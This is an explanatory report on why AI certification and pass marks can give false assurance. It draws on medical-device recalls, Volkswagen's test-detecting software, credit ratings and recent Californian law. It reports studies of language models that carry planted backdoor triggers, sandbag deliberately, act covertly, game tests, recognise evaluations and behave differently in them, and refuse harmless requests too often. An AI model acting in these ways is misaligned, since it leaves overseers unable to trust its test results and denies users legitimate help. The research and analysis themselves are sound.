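The main experiments used simple classifiers that predict from the text alone whether a message will be widely forwarded. The data were 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war. To check the predictions, the researchers measured coverage. The model gives a set of possible answers, calibrated so that it should contain the correct one 90 per cent of the time, and the researchers accepted 88 per cent or more. To check the explanations, they listed how much weight the model gives to each feature of the text and compared this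 list, φ, with the list φ₀ from a reference model:

S = 1 − cos(φ, φ₀)

S is zero if the two models rely on the same features in the same proportions. The limit was 0.20.

| Stress | What the researchers changed | Coverage | Explanation drift S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Tested in May instead of January | fell from 0.93 to 0.82 | almost unaffected |
| Scarcity | Trained on 300 messages instead of 4,000 | 0.91 with 300 | rose from 0.13 to 0.33 |
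| Weaker resources | Removed the smallest 70 per cent of the model's weights | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Contamination | Planted a rare cue in up to 80 per cent of the popular training messages | stayed at about 0.90 | rose from 0.10 to 0.18 |

The model trained on 300 messages would therefore pass a certification based on coverage alone, although it relied on noticeably different features from the reference. Many combinations of features can lead to similar answers, and when there are few examples, chance partly determines which combination a model learns. The pattern was similar for 36,642 Reddit posts about the climate.

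A high S shows only that a model differs from the reference, which may or may not be a fault. For these simple classifiers, the explanations described each model's calculation exactly, and the model itself changed.

The contamination experiment is the most worrying. Once the cue was in the training data, an attacker could add it to any message, and the model misclassified 88 per cent of such messages as popular, up from 28 per cent without the attack. Meanwhile, its measured accuracy rose from 73 to 89 per cent because the cue made the contaminated task easier. Explanation drift was the only measurement that usefully tracked the attack, but it reached 0.18, below the paper's limit of 0.20, so the model would have kept its certificate.

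The method did worse on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers planted a trigger phrase whose success rate rose from 39 per cent to nearly 100. Coverage didn't change, and the explanation check also missed the trigger because it used only messages without the phrase. Even without an attack, the model's explanations varied so much between runs that S was at or above the limit for every size of training set. Shakhovska and colleagues report this as a boundary case. The method therefore can't yet certify the kind of model behind most current chatbots.

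*The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous conference submission, argues that people should not have to understand a model's internals before using it. Hospitals let surgeons operate on the basis of examinations, supervised practice and records of outcomes, without a theory of how surgeons think. The submission also cites a clinical experiment in which looking inside a model would have given a false picture of what it told its users. The rate at which researchers could detect information about a hazard inside the model differed by 53 percentage points from the rate at which that information appeared in the output.

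The submission proposes authorising a particular use of a model rather than the model in general, because ability can change abruptly between similar tasks. In one field experiment, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on a complex managerial problem those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct solution than those who did not. Inspecting a model may reveal a fault that testing missed, but a clean inspection does not prove that the model has no faults.

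### AI medical devices after authorisation

By December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI. Nearly all such devices come to market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This doesn't require a trial on patients. We can use these devices to study what can happen when a regulator authorises a product before there is evidence about its use, but not whether manufacturers over-fit to a metric, because 510(k) has no fixed metric with a pass mark.

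There is little evidence on how cleared AI medical devices affect patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward in time. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 authorised devices to the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent). Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to errors in diagnosis or measurement. Seventy-nine of the recalls (43.4 per cent) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices.

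The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for those with it (margin of error 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, year and medical specialty. Among recalled devices, those with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls, compared with 1.9 for those tested on past data and 2.0 for those tested in a prospective trial. Prospective trials, though more demanding, had no visible advantage here over tests on past data.

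These figures have several weaknesses. The researchers relied on public summaries, so they counted a device as untested if its manufacturer had tested it but published nothing. They also left out software updates that nobody labelled as recalls, and could follow devices cleared after 2022 only briefly. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), makes the link with missing validation look weaker. It followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent for those with one, but most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported problems,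 they estimated a 4.9 per cent chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely. For devices whose public documents didn't say whether there had been a study, the estimated risk was 1.39 times as high, but the margin of error ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference.

The type of product mattered more. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1 per cent of software-only devices.

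Many recalls also have nothing to do with brittleness. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributed three-quarters to software issues, which included scans that the software lost or sent to several patients. Another recall was for low battery life. Better evidence of brittleness would be a device that worked in the manufacturer's study and then failed on a different group of patients. Ren and colleagues come closest to this. They found reports of problems in how people used 31 devices, 12 of which the manufacturers recalled, and they suggest that some problems arise when the setting differs from the original one.

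TruDi, a device that helps surgeons track their instruments inside a patient's head, shows how hard it is to establish the cause of a failure. It had been on sale for about three years when its manufacturer announced in 2021 that it had added AI. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. According to these unconfirmed reports, at least ten people were injured. Most of the reports alleged that the system had given surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

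The device's current owner says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury. The FDA reports can't confirm or refute this, because they aren't designed to determine causes. The totals also don't show the number of reports per operation. If surgeons used TruDi in ten times as many operations after 2021, the number of reports would have risen about tenfold even with no change in safety.

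The FDA (2026) asked in August for comments on how to evaluate devices built on generative AI before release and how to monitor them afterwards.

### Refusing harmless requests

AIRBench contains only dangerous requests, so a model does well on it by refusing. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score but be useless, like the model in Roth and colleagues' example that always gives the same answer.

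A model that refuses too many harmless requests could easily earn a certificate if the test contains only dangerous ones. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Model A refuses 90 per cent of the dangerous requests and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Model B refuses 99 per cent of the dangerous requests and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. B scores higher on the test, but in a day's use it answers only about one fewer dangerous request than A and refuses about 89 more harmless ones.

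B may still be the better choice if the dangerous request was for help with a weapon, but probably not if the 89 people include a nurse asking how much paracetamol is dangerous for a child. A refusal score doesn't help with this decision because it leaves out refusals of harmless requests. For the same reason, the experiment with 20 wordings can't show whether the models that refused most often were recognising danger or were just quick to refuse.

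B's failure is rigidity rather than brittleness, because B behaves just as it did in the test. Retesting it on new dangerous requests would confirm its high score. The assessor would find the fault only by adding harmless requests, especially ones that sound dangerous.

### Holding back a repair

A certificate for version 3.2 of the hospital's software doesn't cover version 3.3, even if the only change is a repair. Suppose the vendor learns that version 3.2 often misses blood tests in letters from the children's ward. The repair costs c to write and is worth B to her. Without a certificate, she would release it whenever B > c. With one, she must also pay R for a new assessment and lose L in sales while she waits for the result, so she releases it only if

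B > c + R + L

A repair worth £40,000 would be worthwhile if the only cost were the £5,000 to write it. The assessment adds £30,000 and lost sales add £20,000, which brings the total to £55,000. Two such repairs released together would be worth £80,000 and cost £60,000, so the vendor has a reason to wait until she finds a second fault. Until then, the hospital uses software with a fault that the vendor knows how to repair.

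A vendor who submits a repaired system for retesting also risks failing. If version 3.2 has a true success rate of 90 per cent and the repair raises it to 91, the new version will still miss the pass mark of 180 out of 200 about one time in four. A vendor who passed by luck the first time has even more reason not to try again. Some regulators reduce these obstacles by letting developers agree certain changes with them in advance.

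It is hard to tell how often this happens, because unreleased repairs leave no public record. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when their study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. They don't say why, and a slow regulatory process is only one possible reason.

Freezing a design can also protect people. One lawsuit over TruDi alleges that the product was arguably safer before its software changed. If so, a rule that made changes expensive would have helped those patients, though it would also have delayed a useful repair.

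## When the system can tell that it is being tested

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. The cars met the American limit for nitrogen oxides, air pollutants that can harm people's health, in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

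An over-fitted system lacks some of the competence its score suggests, and a brittle one fails when conditions change. These cars, by contrast, could run cleanly, at least for the length of a test, but didn't do so in normal driving.

EPA's routine checks on cars already in use had missed the problem. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* traces the discovery to a nonprofit research group that commissioned West Virginia University to test three European diesels, a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5. The road and laboratory results were puzzling. EPA and California's air regulator then investigated and demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what the software did, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. On 25 September EPA told all manufacturers that it would add checks for such software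 to its testing, in a statement reproduced in The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

EPA would not have exposed the software by repeating the same laboratory test, no matter how many cars it tested. The calculation with 2,995 cases has the same weakness, because it assumes that a system behaves the same way in the test and in use.

### How recognition creates a gap

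Suppose the discharge-letter software makes an error in a share a of the letters it treats as part of a test, and in a share b of all other letters. It treats a share q of the test letters as a test, and also a share r of the real ones, by mistake. If the letters are otherwise alike, its error rates are

in the test: q·a + (1 − q)·b

in use: r·a + (1 − r)·b

Subtracting the second from the first gives

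test − use = (q − r) × (a − b)

Recognition causes a gap only if the software can to some extent tell test letters from real ones and handles them differently. Software that recognises every test but handles test and real letters the same way has no gap from recognition.

Suppose the software recognises 80 per cent of test letters as tests, mistakes 5 per cent of real letters for tests, and makes errors in 2 per cent of the letters it takes to be real. If it makes no errors in the letters it takes to be tests, its error rate is 0.4 per cent in the test and 1.9 per cent in use, so the test makes it look better than it is. If it makes errors in 6 per cent of those letters, perhaps because it looks for tricks that aren't there, the rates are 5.2 per cent in the test and 2.2 per cent in use, so the test makes it look worse.

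### Nobody has to write the software

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the program that detected tests, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them without any engineer intending it.

Models were already good at recognising tests in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an experiment in which Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work. All the models guessed "test" too often, so r is not zero, and some real users may get behaviour that a model otherwise shows only in tests.

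*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, examines how this develops during training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario a model has been given. For example, a model playing a factory's record-keeper in a test is metagaming if it reasons that a hidden grader may look for altered figures, but not if it reasons that the manager will notice them, because the manager is part of the scenario. A model can metagame without having decided whether it is in a test, and it can be wrong about what the grader rewards.

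The researchers studied OpenAI's o3 during a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. This stage aimed to improve o3's abilities and came before any safety training. On tests of whether the model behaves as intended, o3 wrote that it was in such a test in 2 per cent of attempts at first and 20.6 per cent later. OpenAI had not trained it on tests of this kind. Metagaming also increased on tests of ability. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because metagaming became more common in a test about falsifying logs while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

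Metagaming did not reliably make the model behave better. In many of the safety tests, the rate of bad behaviour rose or stayed high during this stage, even as the model reasoned more about who might be checking.

Safety training then had mixed effects. In a test where o3 might falsely claim to have finished an impossible programming task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent of attempts. In the log test it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and bad behaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about graders. All these figures depend on what the model writes, so they could miss cases where it recognises a test but doesn't say so.

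Metagaming was very rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and in about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT replies.

### When awareness improves the score

The clearest evidence that detecting a test can make a model look better than it is comes from an earlier study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. The researchers trained two models to read and reason about rules against covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of attempts for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for the smaller o4-mini.

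But the training also made the models more likely to state that they were being tested. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers checked whether this mattered by editing the models' written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed statements about being tested and decreased when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognized the test, as OpenAI itself warns. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the statements themselves and measured the effect on behaviour.

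A certificate based on the trained models' scores would have had the Volkswagen problem, at least in part, because those scores might understate how often the models act covertly when they don't suspect a test.

### Six models that did worse in the test

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, published on 3 November 2026. They examined agents on long tasks in which they come across a warning, restriction or other obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models they studied did worse in the test than in comparable situations in real use.

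Infobae gives the size of the gap as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex. In the test, the models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use. (These last figures are far above the 0.01 per cent in the metagaming study, but they concern different models and only situations that resembled the test.)

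Recognizing a test doesn't seem to explain the gap by itself. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was being evaluated, its performance did not change significantly. Performance depended on what the model thought the test was for. Infobae reports that models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent when they inferred nearly the reverse, that they should resist malicious instructions planted in the material. The overall rate was 46.1 per cent.

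The mistake is understandable because a warning that appears mid-task can look much like a planted instruction, and a model that ignores planted instructions may ignore the warning too.

Those percentages could have another explanation, since a model might guess the test's purpose correctly in the easier cases. To address this, Hsu and Arnesen told the model the purpose, sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly. The correct and incorrect statements shifted success substantially in opposite directions. So a model's belief about a test can change its score without any change in its underlying competence.

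Such beliefs may not account for the whole gap. If every attempt had succeeded at the rate of those with a correct guess, the overall rate would have risen by 15.2 points, which is more than the smallest gap but less than half the largest. The test cases also matched the real ones only approximately, according to Infobae. If the warnings in the test were harder to interpret than those in the Codex records, models would have done worse even without recognising that it was a test, much as image-recognition models did worse on slightly harder photographs. The experiment with stated purposes avoids this problem because it compares results within the same test.

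The sample was also small, with six models and one kind of safety test. OpenAI has a stake in the finding that its models behave better with customers than in the laboratory. The finding may still be right, but other researchers should repeat the study on other companies' models before anyone treats the result as a general rule.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December, calls the result somewhat surprising, because people tend to expect models to behave better when they know they are being tested. It adds that models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful for comparing models, even though its scores were too low.

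The two OpenAI studies may be compatible. In the earlier one, a model that suspected a test may usually have guessed correctly that it was a test of honesty. In the later one, the purpose was easier to mistake. If so, the effect of recognizing a test depends on how obvious the test's purpose is, and an assessor who knows only that a model recognized a test can't predict the direction of the effect.

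Anthropic found another way for a test to make a model look worse. Its researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible to complete as set. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that this model cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the normal version when a task involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It did worse on such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. The model was experimental, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces the same pattern.

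### Ability that a test doesn't reveal

Most of this evidence concerns safety, but a model can also underperform on tests of competence, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya used, o3 learned that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its release. Between the training for ability and the final version, metagaming in this test rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent of attempts, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

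A competence certificate creates the opposite incentive, because a low score keeps the product off the market. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tested this incentive during the training for ability. Reasoning about the test did not rise significantly when a low score would block release, as it did when a high score would. Sandbagging is therefore probably a greater danger in tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, than in a test of how well software summarises letters.

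A model can also underperform without any sign that it has noticed a test. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched programming tasks, some framed as safety research and others as work on improving AI capabilities. According to results quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria under the safety framing and about 16 per cent under the capabilities framing. An OpenAI researcher saw no evidence that the underperformance was strategic and thought Astra might regard the safety tasks as suspicious without wanting to refuse them openly. An assessor who used only the safety framing would have seen about three-fifths of the performance Astra showed under the capabilities framing.

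### Developers' doubts about their own tests

Anthropic says in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company now treats this problem as a limit on its own safety evidence, since it would weaken any conclusion drawn from how the models behave in tests. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but it also wants safety arguments that don't depend on them, such as arguments based on monitoring after release.

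METR (2026), an outside reviewer, had already raised this point in its assessment of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about the tests of whether the model behaves as intended. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of these tests, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

Discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one of its audits this way and still considered the precaution far from enough. The company therefore also examines its models' internal activity during audits for signs that they recognize a test. A judge model rates from 1 to 10 how far this awareness influenced what each model did, and a rating of 6 or more means the evidence connects the awareness to a particular choice.

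For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of audit transcripts reached that level, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The percentage helps estimate q in the formula but not a − b, and a buyer needs both.

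OpenAI's models seem to show the same trend. The company's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI warns that one generation of models may easily identify a test environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation. This is a particular problem for a fixed standard, because its tests stay the same while the models improve.

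### An error that could go either way

Emissions regulators at least knew that Volkswagen's cars did better in tests than on the road. If every AI system did the same, a regulator could raise the pass mark to compensate, although it would be hard to decide by how much. With language models, a regulator might have to raise the pass mark for one system and lower it for another.

Even when the error has the same direction for every model, its size varies from model to model. Suppose two of Hsu and Arnesen's models heeded warnings equally often in real use, but one had the smallest gap between test and real use and the other had the largest. Their test scores would differ by 27.2 points. One could easily pass and the other fail, and the regulator would be wrong to think that the model that passed was safer.

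A longer test reduces the effect of luck, but not the difference between how a system behaves in tests and how it behaves in use. Realistic tests can reduce that difference because the system is less likely to recognise them as tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when OpenAI simulated real use, models showed signs of treating the interaction as a test about as often as they do in production.

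Suppose the pass mark for heeding warnings is 90 per cent. One agent heeds 95 per cent of real warnings but only 80 per cent of those in the test, because it misunderstands the test's purpose. It fails, and customers lose a product that would have served them well. Another agent passes because it heeds 95 per cent of warnings in the test, although it heeds only 80 per cent of real ones. An assessor who has only the test scores will think the second agent is safer. Even when an agent scores 95 per cent in both settings, its certificate is less useful because the buyer can't tell that the test score matches its behaviour in real use.

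## How a pass mark turns into false assurance

A weak test misleads a buyer only if she treats a pass as stronger evidence than it is. How strong it is depends partly on how often unfit systems pass, which she can't tell from the certificate.

### How many certified systems are unfit

Suppose 1,000 developers apply for the discharge-letter certificate and 200 of their systems are unfit for use. A fit system passes 95 per cent of the time and an unfit one 2.6 per cent. About 760 fit systems and 5 unfit ones then receive certificates. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the share of certified systems that are unfit:

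P(unfit, given a pass) = (0.20 × 0.026) / (0.20 × 0.026 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.0068

About 0.7 per cent of certified systems are unfit. This is the share of applicants that are unfit and pass, divided by the share that pass.

Now suppose developers learn to game the test, and an unfit system's chance of passing rises to 41 per cent, roughly the effect of submitting the best of twenty independent versions. Eighty-two unfit systems pass instead of five and make up 9.7 per cent of certified systems, but the certificate looks the same. The assessor might notice that 842 applicants in 1,000 now pass instead of 765, but the number would also rise if developers were writing better software.

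A buyer who picked an applicant at random would get an unfit system 20 per cent of the time. Requiring even the gamed certificate halves that risk to 10 per cent. The certificate misleads her only if she still believes the figure from before applicants gamed the test.

That mistake can be expensive. Suppose an unfit system would cost the hospital £200,000, and spot checks costing £10,000 would prevent the whole loss. Checking is worthwhile if more than 5 per cent of certified systems are unfit. A buyer who assumes the rate is 0.7 per cent expects to lose about £1,400 without the checks, and so reasonably drops them. If gaming has raised the rate to 9.7 per cent, the expected loss is about £19,500, and dropping the checks leaves the hospital £9,500 worse off on average.

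The share of certified systems that are unfit also depends on how many applicants are unfit. If half are, 2.7 per cent of certified systems are unfit without gaming and 30 per cent with it. An assessor can calculate from a test's length how often a system of a given quality would pass, but she usually cannot know how many of her applicants are unfit.

### What a label does to trust

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 members of the public and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 about their reactions to certification labels for AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. A label significantly increased people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it in both situations, and the effect was stronger when the stakes were high.

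So labels influenced people most where a mistake would do the most harm. This may be reasonable, since a medical system calls for more assurance than a music recommendation. The situations were hypothetical, so the researchers had no real system whose quality they could compare with the extra trust, and people may act differently from how they answer a survey. To detect false assurance, an experiment would have to vary the strength of the test behind the label and see whether people's trust varied with it.

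The interviews suggest that labels could ease concerns about privacy and data protection more easily than doubts about how well a model performs. A competence certificate is meant to address those doubts about performance, so it may raise trust less than a privacy seal does. Business buyers, who have contracts and technical staff, may respond differently.

### When the wrong applicants want the seal

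Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked whether websites with trust seals deserved more trust than those without. He used data from SiteAdvisor, which automatically tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Of the sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, 5.4 per cent were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5 per cent of the other sites in his sample. The difference remained among complex commercial sites. A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its holders appeared slightly more trustworthy than other sites.

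Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, meaning that the applicants with the most to gain from a seal are the ones who least deserve it. An honest, well-known shop hardly needs one. If the issuer verifies little, less honest applicants get seals, and the seal becomes a warning sign. Given the figures, untrustworthy sites must have been about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the TRUSTe seal.

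His comparison doesn't show that the seal made any site worse. TRUSTe also dealt mainly with privacy, so a site could have followed its rules and still failed SiteAdvisor's tests for other reasons. But few visitors would have known this, and almost 95 per cent of the certified sites were fine, so an ordinary visitor would have had little chance of finding out that the seal was misleading.

A test that rejects most unfit applicants protects well against adverse selection. If 95 per cent of fit systems and 2.6 per cent of unfit ones pass, developers of unfit systems would have to be about 37 times as likely to apply as developers of fit ones for a certified system to be no more likely to be fit than an average one. If gaming raises the pass rate for unfit systems to 41 per cent, they need be only 2.3 times as likely to apply. Gaming and adverse selection therefore make each other worse, and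 a cheap voluntary certificate is more exposed to their combined effect than one that every seller must have.

### What a pass earns in Europe

Authorities rely on a pass, as buyers do. Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, they must presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, so a company that follows a standard on quality management gains no presumption that its software is accurate.

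The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure. If a standards committee defined that level with a benchmark and a pass mark, any system that reached the mark would be presumed accurate enough, even if its developer had over-fitted it to the benchmark. An official who suspected over-fitting would first have to collect evidence against the presumption.

Following a standard can also spare a developer an outside check. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk biometric system may do its own assessment if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards, but needs an outside body if it hasn't. Providers of most other systems on the Act's high-risk list, such as software for sorting job applications, assess their own products anyway. All of these systems carry the CE mark, so a buyer who takes the mark to mean independent testing will often be wrong.

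Despite the presumption, authorities can still order a provider to correct or withdraw a system that complies with the Act but endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The presumption will also have little practical effect until the high-risk duties apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in July postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

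### Two Californian laws

California's legislature considered giving developers of certified AI models an advantage in court, then decided against it. The official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early draft of the bill would have let private organisations certify models under the state Attorney General's supervision. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care.

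A patient who sues for negligence already has to prove that the developer was careless. The presumption would have made this harder, because the certificate would have counted in the developer's favour until she produced evidence to overcome it. The presumption would also have made the certificate more valuable, which would have increased the temptation to game whatever test the certifier used.

The text Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is very different and no longer includes the presumption. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit performed under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The wording refers only to the audit taking place, so courts will have to decide how much a good or bad result matters. Failing to follow such a standard doesn't by itself make a developer liable, and developers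 don't have to be audited to operate in the state.

The law instead covers the assessors. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set out how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization", a title for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed an earlier version in July. That version would have created a commission to write two standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems that substantially exceed it. The legislature removed both standards, so the final law contains no state test or pass mark.

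BSA, a software industry association, objected that an earlier version of the bill risked "prematurely privileging particular methodologies, benchmarks, or approaches". The final text reduces that danger by leaving the methods to the applicants, but a state designation could still give an immature method more authority than it deserves. The agency must publish a statement that its criteria don't endorse any AI system, but people who see only a logo may never read it.

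Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced his bill in a press release titled *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Further down, the release describes the framework as voluntary and starting on 1 January. Someone who read only the headline might think that California will assess AI systems, when it will decide who may call themselves an approved assessor.

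A companion law, AB 1405, bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering as an auditor from 1 January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a covered audit might not measure how well the AI works. The law gives audited developers no protection from lawsuits.

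The law's most useful provision against false assurance requires the audit report to describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in the evidence. A hospital's buyer would learn a lot from that description. But the auditor must give the report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require the company to show it to customers.

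AB 1405 also requires auditors to be independent. They may not assess their own work or have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, though reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as one. An earlier version would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the client within a year of the audit. The final version forbids only seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job during the audit. Similarly, under SB 813 a verification organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

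### An assessor the developer can replace

A fixed fee removes the most direct incentive to pass a client, but the assessor still wants to be hired again. Suppose a client pays £50,000 a year and would stay for ten years if all went well, for a total of £500,000. Failing the client's system sends the client to a competitor, while passing an unfit system carries a 5 per cent chance of a scandal that costs the assessor £2 million, an expected loss of £100,000. Passing the system is financially better until the chance of a scandal reaches 25 per cent.

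Many assessors would refuse to think this way, but they may lose clients to more lenient firms, which after some years will have most of the business.

A developer can benefit from choosing its assessor even when every assessor is honest. Suppose five firms run their own tests, and each has a 2.6 per cent chance of wrongly passing a given unfit system. If their errors are independent and the developer keeps applying until one firm passes the system, the system's chance of being certified rises to about 12 per cent. If every applicant did this, about 3 per cent of certified systems would be unfit instead of 0.7 per cent.

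The best-documented failure of this arrangement is in credit ratings. In the years before 2008, American banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities, so the top grade, AAA, was worth a great deal. According to Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, if an agency's employee thought a security didn't deserve AAA, the bank took its business to a more compliant agency.

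According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report (2011), the rating agency Moody's gave AAA ratings to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. It later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year.

Downgrades on that scale don't prove that fees corrupted the ratings, because an honest agency that wrongly expected house prices to keep rising would have made many of the same mistakes. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) provides more specific evidence from 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of other debts. A leading agency had a mathematical model to calculate how much of each deal could be rated AAA, but the agency often rated more than that amount AAA. The deals with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

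This case can be used to argue both for and against fixed metrics. A computable standard that nobody could override would have prevented those adjustments. But the agency had a computable standard and departed from it when clients wanted a better answer. Anyone who writes a numerical standard for AI also has to decide who may depart from the number and who will find out when they do.

AI evaluators reportedly face similar pressure. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators have been telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand and doesn't show that anyone has softened a finding. But it identifies a dependence that rules about fees don't address, because even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's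 permission to examine an unreleased model.

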